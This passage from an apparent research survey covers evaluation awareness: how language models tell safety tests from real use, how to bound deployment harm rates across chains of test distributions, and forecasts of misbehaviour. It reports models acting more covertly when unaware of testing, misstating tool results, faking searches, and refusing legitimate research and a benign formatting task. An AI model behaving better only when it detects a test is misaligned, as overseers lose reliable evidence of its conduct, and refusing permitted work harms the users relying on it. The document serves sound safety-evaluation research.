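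Mixing can also happen by accident. Suppose judges recognise every scenario in a test suite, and the developer replaces a fifth of the scenarios with real sessions. The real sessions win half of their comparisons, so the average win rate rises from 0% to 10%, even though the remaining scenarios are no more realistic than before. Publishing each scenario's win rate alongside the average would reveal this.

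### Continuing real transcripts

The third construction starts from deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes a real conversation with an older model, keeps everything up to a chosen user message, and has the new model write the next response. The task, user, files and history before that response are all real and already consistent with one another.

The evaluator can make a chain by moving the cut from the first message towards the end of the session, as with the rows of blocks in the cryptographic example. A late cut stays closest to deployment, but the older model has already made most of the decisions. If the coding agent does damage only after twenty steps of its own, a single new response won't reveal it. An early cut tests more of the new model's behaviour but relies more on simulation.

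For a coding agent, the difficult part is what happens after the cut, when the new model runs a command that the old one never ran. OpenAI's researchers used a second language model to simulate the tool responses and tested it on employees' coding sessions. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that a repeated command gets the original response
- a copy of the code from the right moment, in a container where the simulator can run commands
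- a searchable database of past commands and responses
- read-only access to network services.

A judge model saw the shared opening and two endings, one real and one simulated. The simulated ending passed as the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds. Each kind also helped by itself. This is the best result for any single link in the published work on coding agents, but it comes from one judge, GPT-5.4, which also simulated the tools. A more capable model might notice more differences between the endings.

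The researchers also split their forecast errors into two parts, which form a chain of two links. The first link goes from simulations in which the new model continues the old model's conversations to simulations in which it continues its own. The second goes from the latter simulations to production. The two errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel, which improves the forecast, but the bound has to add their sizes because the cancellation can't be relied on to happen again. Simulation caused most of the largest errors. One kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common in production as forecast. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

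*Trace2Eval* (2026) instead restarts a real coding session from the beginning. It recovers the user's request, the files and the software environment, and has a new agent do the whole job. The recovered tasks keep more of the variety of real requests than SWE-bench, a popular benchmark that consists mostly of bug fixes. The coding agent's evaluator could use these tasks as D_2 if the company kept enough of each session to rebuild it.

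### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

The clearest published example of an intermediate distribution in a safety test comes from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The team tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research when working as research assistants in an AI company. It built the tests on Petri and inspected the requests that Claude Code sends so that it could imitate Claude Code's system prompt and tools.

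For deployment data, the team used AISI's own Claude Code sessions, reconstructed from logged requests. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the team ran those tasks again in the simulated environment. This gave three sets of sessions:

1. ordinary tasks in the real environment
2. the same ordinary tasks in the simulated environment
3. sabotage scenarios in the simulated environment.

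Comparing the first two sets isolates awareness caused by the environment, such as implausible tool responses, and comparing the last two isolates awareness caused by the task. The three sets form a chain of two links, although Souly and colleagues did not set out to bound a harm rate with it.

On the environment link, the three Claude models each picked the session in a pair that was more likely to be an evaluation. The best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. A score of 62% implies a distance of at least 0.13, so even this link would be too wide for the coding agent's company. Scores below chance aren't automatically reassuring, because a judge that is right 40% of the time becomes right 60% of the time if someone reverses its answers. The real sessions also all came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge saw simulated sessions of its own, so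 differences in style between models could have affected the scores in either direction.

The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise. All the judges tended to distinguish them from real sessions, and they often cited the high stakes in their reasoning. Imitating Claude Code did help, since Sonnet 4.5 rated the resulting sessions as less test-like than standard Petri's 74% of the time. Unprompted, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without a reasoning step and 17.1% with one. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively.

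Souly and colleagues argue that awareness caused by the task may not matter if deployment contains the same tasks, because the model would be just as suspicious there. Evidence from Kissane and colleagues supports this. Among real conversations, Sonnet 4.5 tended to label the harmful ones as tests. So the fair comparison for a sabotage scenario is a real session with similar stakes. But few such sessions exist, and models probably don't yet do some of the work the scenarios describe.

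The team found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few sessions, and the ones that people reviewed were all false alarms. But Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research, and a judge that checks only for sabotage would score a refusal as harmless. The scenarios varied four factors, so the team could change one at a time. Changing the purpose of the research had a large effect on refusals. Telling the model that the research would change a different model instead of itself had no overall effect. Sonnet 4.5 also refused a real request outside the tests, when the team asked it to format text describing these scenarios.

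### Petri 2.0

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adopts AISI's distinction and tries to remove clues in the environment while leaving the task alone. A classifier checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. Anthropic's researchers also rewrote the scenarios by hand, adding specific names and places, removing wording that suggested nobody was watching, and moving opportunities for bad behaviour to later, less obvious points.

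They tested both changes on ten target models, with two models as auditors and three as judges. Evaluation awareness fell for most targets, especially recent Claude models. For the Claude models, the median relative drop was 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the rewritten scenarios alone and 47.3% with both. If the two effects were independent, the combined drop would be about 51%, so the effects overlap only a little.

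A drop of 47.3% would take a model that mentions being tested in 20% of audits down to about 10.5%. This reduction is useful, but it doesn't bound the advantage on any link. The researchers adjusted the scenarios to reduce spoken awareness, and they have no firm evidence of how much unspoken awareness fell. The changes also had a side effect like the one in the power-station audit. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, and the transcripts suggest that some overlooked the better-hidden opportunities.

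Evaluators also risk making safety tests tidier than real use. Some developers leave coding agents running overnight in a loop that repeats the same demand until the code passes every test. An evaluator who removed all such pressure because it looked artificial would make the safety test less like those deployments.

### Making deployment resemble the test

The company can also close the gap by restricting the deployment. It could give the agent a copy of the repository in a sealed container, with fake credentials and the same system prompt and session-length limit as in the test. An engineer would then review each change and apply it to the live system. This removes the link from D_5 to D_6, because the agent never receives live permissions. However, the reviews take up the engineer's time, and the agent can no longer do jobs that need live access, such as repairing a production database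 during an outage. If the engineer starts approving changes without reading them, much of the original risk returns.

A company can also restrict which tasks the agent receives. Let p_0(x) and p_k(x) be the probabilities of a situation x in the sandbox and at the company, and suppose a filter accepts each company task with probability

min(1, p_0(x)/p_k(x)).

If the two distributions are d apart, the filter accepts a fraction 1 − d of the tasks. Each situation is at most 1/(1 − d) times as common among accepted tasks as it was in the sandbox, so the harm rate on accepted tasks is at most h(D_0)/(1 − d).

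In the earlier example, 30% of sandbox tasks and 60% of company tasks involve a database, and the two settings are otherwise alike. The filter accepts every other kind of task and half of the database tasks. The agent then handles 70% of the company's work, with a harm rate of at most 0.1%/0.7, or about 0.14%. Without the filter, the additive bound would be 30.1%. The guarantee is much stronger with the filter, but the agent doesn't handle the remaining 30% of the company's work, which is all database work and may be what the company most wanted help with.

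In practice the company doesn't know these probabilities, and its filter has to decide before it can see the whole session. If the true distance is 0.99, an exact filter would reject 99% of the work. A cruder rule, such as accepting only the programming languages, task types and tools that appeared in the tests, is more realistic but gives no exact guarantee. The developer should run the tests with the same restrictions, because a refused command or missing tool that the agent encounters only at the company would be a sign of deployment.

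The restrictions also need testing. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends two sandboxes before an agent gets real tools, one to test whether it attempts unsafe actions and another to test whether someone can get it to bypass the software that enforces the rules. The company can then relax one restriction at a time, after the developer has tested the agent on the kind of task that the change would allow.

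## Measuring how well adjacent distributions can be told apart

Every bound on a chain requires a measure of how much each pair of adjacent distributions differs. Evaluators can't sum the differences in probability over all possible coding sessions, so they usually train a classifier to tell samples from the two distributions apart. If the classifier sorts new sessions better than chance, the distributions differ by at least as much as its accuracy implies.

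### The classifier two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analyse this procedure, which Friedman had proposed in 2003. For the coding agent, the two sides might be D_2, with fixed tool responses, and D_3, with responses modelled on recorded ones. The test has five steps:

1. Collect equal numbers of sessions from D_2 and D_3 and label each with its source.
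2. Shuffle the sessions and set some of them aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the sessions set aside.
5. Calculate how often a classifier would do this well if the two distributions were identical.

If the distributions are identical, the classifier's accuracy on n held-out sessions is roughly Gaussian with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n), so it would get 540 or more of 1,000 sessions right about 0.6% of the time. When half of the held-out sessions come from each distribution, the advantage is twice the accuracy minus 1. For 540 correct out of 1,000, the advantage is 0.08, with a margin of error of about 0.06.

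The classifier also helps explain the gap. If it is most confident about sessions in which an outside service replied instantly, the evaluator knows to fix the reply times in D_2.

A test needs few samples to detect a large difference between two distributions. In one of Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, a small neural network was used to distinguish positive from negative facial expressions. With about 200 held-out photographs, the test detected the difference in 99.7% of trials. When both sets of photographs had the same mixture of expressions, it gave a false alarm in 0.2% of trials.

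### The H-divergence

A trained classifier is one distinguisher, but a bound on a link has to cover a whole class of them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define a distance for this purpose. For a class H of yes-or-no rules, the H-divergence between two distributions D and D′ is

d_H(D, D′) = 2 · max |Pr_D[h(x) = 1] − Pr_D′[h(x) = 1]|,

where the maximum is over all rules h in H. (Strictly, it is a supremum.) The H-divergence is therefore twice the best advantage that any rule in the class achieves. If H contains the agent followed by the judge, half the H-divergence limits the change in the harm rate across the link. Ben-David and colleagues used a close relative of this distance to bound how often a classifier errs on a new kind of data, such as a sentiment classifier trained on book reviews and then used on reviews of clothes.

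Restricting the class makes the distance measurable. Nobody can estimate the total variation distance accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. Take 1,000 sessions from each side, all different. A rule that memorises both lists separates the samples perfectly, even if the two distributions are identical. A limited class can't memorise so much. The usual measure of its capacity is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. With m samples from each side and a VC dimension of d, Ben-David and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true H-divergence exceeds the one in the samples by at most

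4 · √((d·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m).

Their experiments used linear rules on 1,600 word features, for which d is 1,601. This formula requires about 40 billion samples from each side to guarantee, at 95% confidence, that the true best advantage is at most 0.002 above the best one in the samples. Worst-case formulas often greatly overestimate the number of samples needed, but linear rules on these features are also a tiny class compared with what a language model can compute.

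The formula also assumes we know the rule that best separates the samples. Finding that rule is computationally intractable for most useful classes of rules, even linear ones. Ben-David and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier instead, and note that this gives only a lower bound, whereas their theorem needs an upper bound.

### What a failed classifier proves

If a classifier can tell two adjacent distributions apart on held-out sessions, that proves they differ, regardless of how the classifier was trained or why it works. Failure doesn't prove that they are the same, because a larger classifier, the same one with more training data, or the model under test might still tell them apart.

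A test can also miss a real difference because its sample is too small, even when its classifier does better than chance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the probability of detecting a real difference. Suppose the classifier has a true advantage of 0.002, meaning it is right 50.1% of the time, and the evaluator holds out 2,000 sessions. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the difference about 6% of the time. If the advantage were 0.02, ten times what the evaluator can tolerate, the test would still miss it 77% of the time. "No significant difference" is therefore very weak evidence that ε_i is small. The evaluator needs an upper confidence limit on the classifier's advantage, and some reason to think that other distinguishers would do no better.

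A more flexible classifier can find subtler differences, but it needs more sessions for training, which leaves fewer for measuring its accuracy.

### From AUROC to advantage

Most studies of evaluation awareness report an AUROC, which an evaluator has to convert before using it in a chain. Suppose a classifier gives each session a score, and the evaluator flags every session scoring above some threshold as a test. Let y be the fraction of test sessions flagged and x the fraction of deployment sessions flagged by mistake. The advantage at that threshold is y − x. The AUROC is the area under the curve of y against x as the threshold varies.

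Suppose that no threshold has an advantage above d. Then y is never more than x + d, and it can't exceed 1 either. The curve therefore stays out of a triangle in the top left corner of the unit square, whose two short sides have length 1 − d. The area of that triangle is (1 − d)²/2, so an AUROC of a must satisfy

a ≤ 1 − (1 − d)²/2.

Solving for d gives

d ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − a)).

An AUROC of 0.89 therefore implies that some threshold has an advantage of at least 1 − √0.22, or about 0.53. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) derives the same inequality with a short integral. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies it in the opposite direction, to argue that detectors must become unreliable as AI text gets closer to human text. It also shows that the inequality can't be tightened in general, because some pairs of distributions satisfy it with equality.

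The conversion can only prove a gap, because an AUROC of 0.5 doesn't show that the classifier's advantage is zero. Suppose the classifier gives every company session a score of 0.5 and gives each sandbox session either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The AUROC is 0.5, yet a threshold of 0.9 flags half of the sandbox sessions and none of the company sessions, which is an advantage of 0.5.

Rare clues are a more likely problem. If 1% of the company's sessions contain a sign of real deployment and the settings are otherwise identical, the best possible AUROC is about 0.505. In most tables this would round to chance, but the advantage is 0.01, five times the 0.002 the evaluator allowed per link.

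### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues made the first large measurement in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each transcript came from an evaluation or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models, with an AUROC of 0.83, and people in a small comparison reached 0.92. On agent transcripts, the best model reached 0.95, which implies an advantage of at least 0.68.

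*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated this work with newer models and data. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from 29 evaluations and 333 from deployment. The evaluations included software engineering tasks, hacking exercises and tests of honesty. The deployment transcripts included logs that developers published from their own coding agents and chatbot conversations that users shared.

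A judge model read each transcript and answered up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the interaction probably came from a test suite or a production setting. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. Needham and colleagues had used one set of questions for all models. Li and colleagues started with 20 questions and used a fifth of the transcripts to search for the best combination for each judge. This raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 in the six judges they compared.

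All twelve judges did much better than chance. The table lists the eight closed models and the advantage each AUROC implies. The four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

| Judge | Released | AUROC | Advantage at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
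| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

Within each company's models, the newest had the highest score. The Google and OpenAI comparisons are more informative, because Haiku is Anthropic's small model and Opus may have scored higher more because of its size than its date. In some of the evaluations, each judge read fresh transcripts of its own behaviour, so the scores depend partly on how recognisable those transcripts were. Still, the newest judges in the study date from March 2026, and current models would do better if the trend has continued.

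Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83 on Needham and colleagues' transcripts and 0.76 on the new ones, although the questions changed as well as the data. An AUROC depends on the model, the questions and the two collections of transcripts being compared, so an evaluator can't assume that the same score will hold in the coding agent's sandbox.

### How closely the two classes match

The two classes in EvalDetectBench differ in several ways that have little to do with testing. Agent sessions make up 24% of the evaluation transcripts and 44% of the deployment transcripts, so a rule that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would have an advantage of about 0.20 without using the content. The judges saw no labelled examples, so they couldn't have learned this rule, but a judge that already tended to regard short questions as tests would have benefited.

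Some of the labels are also debatable. The deployment class contains 20 prompts from a red-teaming exercise, in which people tried to provoke bad answers, and both classes include transcripts from a collection called Real Toxicity Prompts. Such labels probably lower the AUROC.

Li and colleagues studied another mismatch. Deployment transcripts usually come from many models, and they suspected that each model's style affects the judges, so they had six models judge transcripts written by each of the six. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. The main cause was style rather than the tasks. When the judges answered the same opening messages themselves, the ranking reversed, and Opus 4.5's tasks looked the most like tests.

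Even rewriting the last nine messages with the judge's own model did not remove the effect. The original writer still explained about 10% of the variation. This matters for intermediate distributions that continue real transcripts, because the part the evaluator keeps still has the older model's style. Li and colleagues recommend using deployment transcripts from the judge's own model family. Where these aren't available, they adjust the scores statistically, which raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07. The figures in the table don't include this adjustment, so they may be somewhat low.

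Li and colleagues treat a direct question as an upper bound on a model's awareness of being tested, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But the result depends heavily on the question. When asked about the motivation behind software engineering tests and a set of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 called at most 5% of them evaluations, but when asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it called more than 89% of them evaluations. Someone who had asked only about motivation would have concluded that GPT-5.4 could hardly recognise these tests.

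Models also disagree about what counts as a clue. One transcript contained a request for a financial spreadsheet and a note that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note as decisive evidence of a test, but GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work gets reviewed too. A judge might also answer dishonestly to hide what it can recognise, and Li and colleagues did not test for that.

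### Probes and spoken awareness

A probe avoids this problem by reading a model's activations instead of asking it anything. But a probe can use any feature that differs between its two sets of training examples. Devbunova (2026) tested this on a model with 8 billion parameters in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* She trained probes in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages of similar length, and then had another model rewrite real users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probes had learned to recognise the format of a benchmark. They labelled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluations, but none of the test items that looked like casual conversation.

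Devbunova then trained new probes on all four combinations of format and purpose. These mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all of the conversational test items. This suggests that the model represents the purpose of a prompt separately from its format. The evidence is limited, though, because the training and test examples came from the same four collections, and a probe could have learned to recognise the collections rather than the purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) raises the same concern and adds controls for such artefacts.

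In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared probes with the models' text output. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or to an evaluator. They tested it on real chats and on prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. In six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7, which implies an advantage of at least 0.22.

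The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another model graded 3,000 of each model's responses to MASK prompts for such remarks on a scale from 0 to 3, and at least 93.9% of every model's responses scored 0. A distinguisher that used only these remarks would have an advantage of at most about 0.06, assuming that the models don't suspect a test more often in real chats. The probe's score for a prompt correlated only weakly with whether the model mentioned being tested, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model. In most of the models, the correlation was about as strong for a random direction.

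Pushing the activations towards the "evaluation" side of the probe made models mention tests more. In the four models the researchers tried, the average grade rose by about 0.2 to 1.5 points at its peak. So the direction can affect what a model says, even though it doesn't normally predict what the model says.

Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts in the two datasets differ in topic, style and length, as well as in whether they are tests. They think these other differences are unlikely to dominate, because the pairs used to build the probe matched in those respects. This is a reasonable defence of how they built the probe, but it doesn't settle how the probe separates the test data, because a direction built from 16 pairs may also respond to formal language or to requests for false statements. In one of the six models, the probe worked well only in the earliest layers, which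 probably reflect wording more than meaning. Rewriting the MASK prompts as casual chats and the chats as benchmark items, as Devbunova did, would be a better check.

Format is a confounding factor when testing whether models understand that they are being tested, but it is a real difference when bounding the harm rate, since a model can act on format as easily as on anything else. It counts toward the bound only if it differs between the two adjacent distributions being compared. A probe that separates school mathematics problems from chats therefore provides no evidence about whether D_2 and D_3 can be told apart, because the tickets and files are the same in both.

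### What a small advantage costs to measure

Suppose the evaluator has a trained distinguisher and wants to know its advantage to within 0.002 with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that holds for any sample size. The average of n independent answers, each 0 or 1, misses the true rate by t or more with probability at most

2e^(−2nt²).

The advantage is the difference between two rates, so it is enough to know each rate to within 0.001, with a 2.5% chance of error on each. Setting 2e^(−2n·0.001²) equal to 0.025 gives about 2.2 million sessions from each side. Applying the inequality to the difference directly reduces this to about 920,000. The usual Gaussian approximation gives 480,000, but it does not guarantee the error bound.

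The evaluator needs fewer samples when the distinguisher rarely answers 1, because two rates that are both close to zero can't differ by much. An answer that is 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. Bernstein's inequality takes this variance into account and gives about 4,900 sessions from each distribution when the distinguisher answers 1 in 0.1% of sessions from both. The evaluator doesn't know these rates beforehand and has to estimate the variance from the same data, which takes several times as many sessions but still far fewer than two million.

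All these figures assume that sessions are independent, but sessions from the same engineer are not. The figures also exclude the data needed to train the distinguisher.

A collection the size of EvalDetectBench would be far too small to measure a narrow link. With 413 and 333 transcripts, the margin of error on a distinguisher's advantage can be as large as 0.07, which is 35 times the allowance of 0.002. The collection was large enough for Li and colleagues because they measured a wide gap.

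### Measuring links instead of ends

These studies compare the two ends of a chain, or stand-ins for them, so they don't show which links are responsible for the gap.

Work on making tests more realistic has mostly followed the same pattern. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared each version of their audits with real transcripts, and seldom with the version before it. But the same comparison can help tell two versions apart, by pairing an audit of unknown version with a real transcript and asking the judge which looks more real. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both target and judge, the judge chose the audit 10% of the time before the revisions to the auditor's moves and 26% afterwards, which gives an advantage of 0.16 in distinguishing the two versions. Other judges might separate them much better, so 0.16 is a lower limit on the width of the link.

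The case study by Souly and colleagues comes closest to measuring every link. Its paired comparisons left out the link from ordinary tasks in the simulated environment to the sabotage scenarios. But the researchers also showed models single transcripts from those two sets and from real sessions, and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models said yes about equally often for ordinary tasks in the real and simulated environments, and much more often for the sabotage scenarios. For this distinguisher, nearly all of the gap between real sessions and sabotage scenarios comes from the link where the task changes.

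No published study appears to do this systematically for a safety test. For the coding agent, an experiment could go as follows:

1. Collect 10,000 sessions from each distribution up to D_5, all from the same agent, and 10,000 recorded sessions from the company. If the company's sessions come from an older agent, run that agent in D_5 as well, so that both sides of the last comparison have the same style.
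2. Hold out whole projects rather than single sessions, so that a classifier can't succeed by recognising a project from its training data.
3. Train several distinguishers on each link, including a fine-tuned copy of the agent, a probe and a prompted judge with questions chosen for it. Add crude ones that see only the length or the format.
4. Repeat the procedure on two random halves of one distribution, where it should find nothing. Then plant a known clue in 1% of the sessions in one half and record which distinguishers find it.
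5. Run every distinguisher on every distribution, including the two ends.
6. Report the largest advantage on each link with its margin of error, along with every distinguisher that failed.

The crude distinguishers serve a similar purpose to Hasan's controls for comparing two models' answers. One of his classifiers received only the prompts, which were the same for both models, so any success would have exposed a flaw in the experiment. The planted clue makes a distinguisher's failure somewhat informative, because it shows what the distinguisher could have found. It doesn't show whether the distinguisher would detect a clue that nobody thought to plant.

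The distinguishers should also play no part in building the distributions. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' method, the target model helps to revise the audits and then judges the result. Some of the improvement may come from removing only the clues that model uses, leaving others in place.

If the evaluator trains on half of the sessions from each distribution and holds out the other 5,000, the margin of error on each link would be at most about 0.02. That is too large to confirm that a link is within an allowance of 0.002, but the test would still find links with advantages far above the allowance. Step 5 also provides a check on the classifiers, because the best possible advantages on the links must add up to at least the advantage between the ends. If a judge separates the ends with an advantage of 0.53 and the best results on the links add up to only 0.30, then, sampling error aside, the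 classifiers have underestimated the advantage on at least one link. Running the judge on every distribution in the chain would then show which links to examine.

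## Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in use

If a classifier can tell sandbox sessions from real ones, the coding agent could behave differently in the two settings, but it might not. To find out, someone has to apply the same judge to the same model in both settings, which usually means waiting until after release.

### Forecasts made from real conversations

The most detailed comparison of this kind is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which draws on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. For each new model, the researchers took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write its own reply to a user's message. A grading model checked these replies for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. After each release, the same grading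 model checked the new model's replies to real users.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
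| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts were very good, but the last two pointed in the wrong direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across all the releases was off by a factor of 1.5.

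The simulation was better at predicting large changes than small ones. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have provoked bad behaviour before. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the usual test did so for 7. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the usual test in 9.

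The simulation was about as accurate overall as a much cruder forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and the planned statistical test showed no advantage. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 comparisons, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change.

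OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. According to the full paper, the researchers registered forecasts before the release in March, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts therefore came after the release, but the outcomes could not have influenced them.

The seriousness of these errors depends on whether the bound limits the difference between two rates or their ratio. The calculator forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, but the absolute error was 0.00034, about a sixth of the 0.002 that the coding agent's evaluator allowed per link. The largest absolute error, for statements the model's own reasoning treated as untrue, was 0.00195. An additive allowance of 0.002 between simulation and real use would therefore have held for all 20 behaviours. A ratio bound that let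 rates rise by up to 22% would have failed for nine of them, ignoring sampling error. These results come from one model and one set of graders, so an allowance of 0.002 may not be enough for another model.

The deployment distribution also changes over time. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system prompt. Whatever the cause, a harm rate measured in one month may not hold in the next, even if the model's weights stay the same.

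Most of this evidence concerns chat. The researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files and sessions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They studied coding agents separately, using about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were just about within the error bars of the rates in real sessions. This is the closest published result to what the coding agent's company needs, though its engineers may use an agent quite differently from the way OpenAI's employees do.

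Outside evaluators usually can't access such data, so the researchers tried WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave more often, the WildChat forecasts were right about 64% of the time.

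### How often models take each setting for a test

The same study measured how test-like each setting seemed to GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and classified it as a test or real use. Other graders searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee it.

| Setting | Called a test when asked | Remarks on an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
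|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Scheming means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The copy of GPT-5.2 identified tests mostly by obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

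OpenAI concludes that models don't seem able to distinguish simulated from real conversations, but the figures show a tiny difference that is probably not due to chance. The rates of 5.38% and 5.12% give an advantage of 0.0026, with a margin of error of about 0.0012 if the conversations are independent. That advantage already exceeds an allowance of 0.002, and a classifier trained specifically to separate the two kinds of conversation might find a larger one. The comparison also favoured the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversations, and the change in style could be a clue.

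A model that doesn't mention a test may still recognise it. In tests for reward hacking, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 1.2% of runs, while its copy, when asked, recognised every run as a test. In a scheming test about sabotaging maths problems, the copy recognised all of the nearly 300 runs as tests, but the model never mentioned being tested. Asking directly may overstate what a model notices while working, but counting remarks could miss nearly all of it.

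Comparing how often a model mentions being tested is also different from comparing how it behaves. Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in the tests that *Beam Model Technical Report* describes. This rate could be different in use, even if Beam mentioned being tested equally often in both settings.

### When recognising a test changes behaviour

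*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes two experiments in which Apollo Research and OpenAI edited a model's reasoning to find out whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour. The model behaved covertly more often when the researchers removed statements about being tested, and less often when they inserted such statements from other transcripts. Both results suggest that the model behaved better partly because it thought it was in a test. The effect was partial, and Hobbhahn suggests that a model may still recognise the test to some extent after the visible statements are deleted.

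The kind of test a model thinks it is in also affects its behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (ICML 2026) examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on FORTRESS, a set of prompts about security and public-safety risks. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. To check that the reasoning caused the difference, the researchers inserted remarks of each kind at the start of reasoning that had originally contained neither. Ten of the 11 remarks shifted compliance in the predicted direction.

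A single rate of evaluation awareness can therefore be misleading. Suppose a model mentions a test of its abilities in 10% of sessions and a test of its limits in another 10%. Making the sessions more realistic might halve the combined rate by removing only the mentions of ability tests. The model would still mention tests of its limits as often as before. Those mentions go with more refusals, so the model might still look safer in testing than it is in use.

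The wording of a prompt can affect a model's behaviour even when no single part of it seems to. A single-author forum post describes roughly 32,000 runs on six leading or near-leading models. Whether a whole prompt was labelled as evaluation or deployment predicted shifts in how often the models refused. No single inserted clause had a significant effect, though small effects may have added up. The author found that the prompt's framing was a more reliable predictor than what the models wrote about tests in their reasoning. The results are correlational, so the labelled prompts may differ in other ways that affect refusals. Nobody appears to have replicated the results.

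Changes too small to detect at each link of a chain can add up to a significant difference between its ends. Suppose an evaluator adds three clauses one at a time, with 1,000 runs at each stage, and the refusal rate rises from 20% to 22%, then 24%, then 26%. The margin of error on each comparison is about 3.6 points, so none of the three links shows a significant change, but the 6-point difference between the two ends is significant. An evaluator who counted each insignificant link as zero would wrongly conclude that the clauses had no effect. Adding the links' upper confidence limits instead gives a bound of about 17 points, which is valid but much too loose. If the evaluator can run the model at both ends, it's better to compare them directly.

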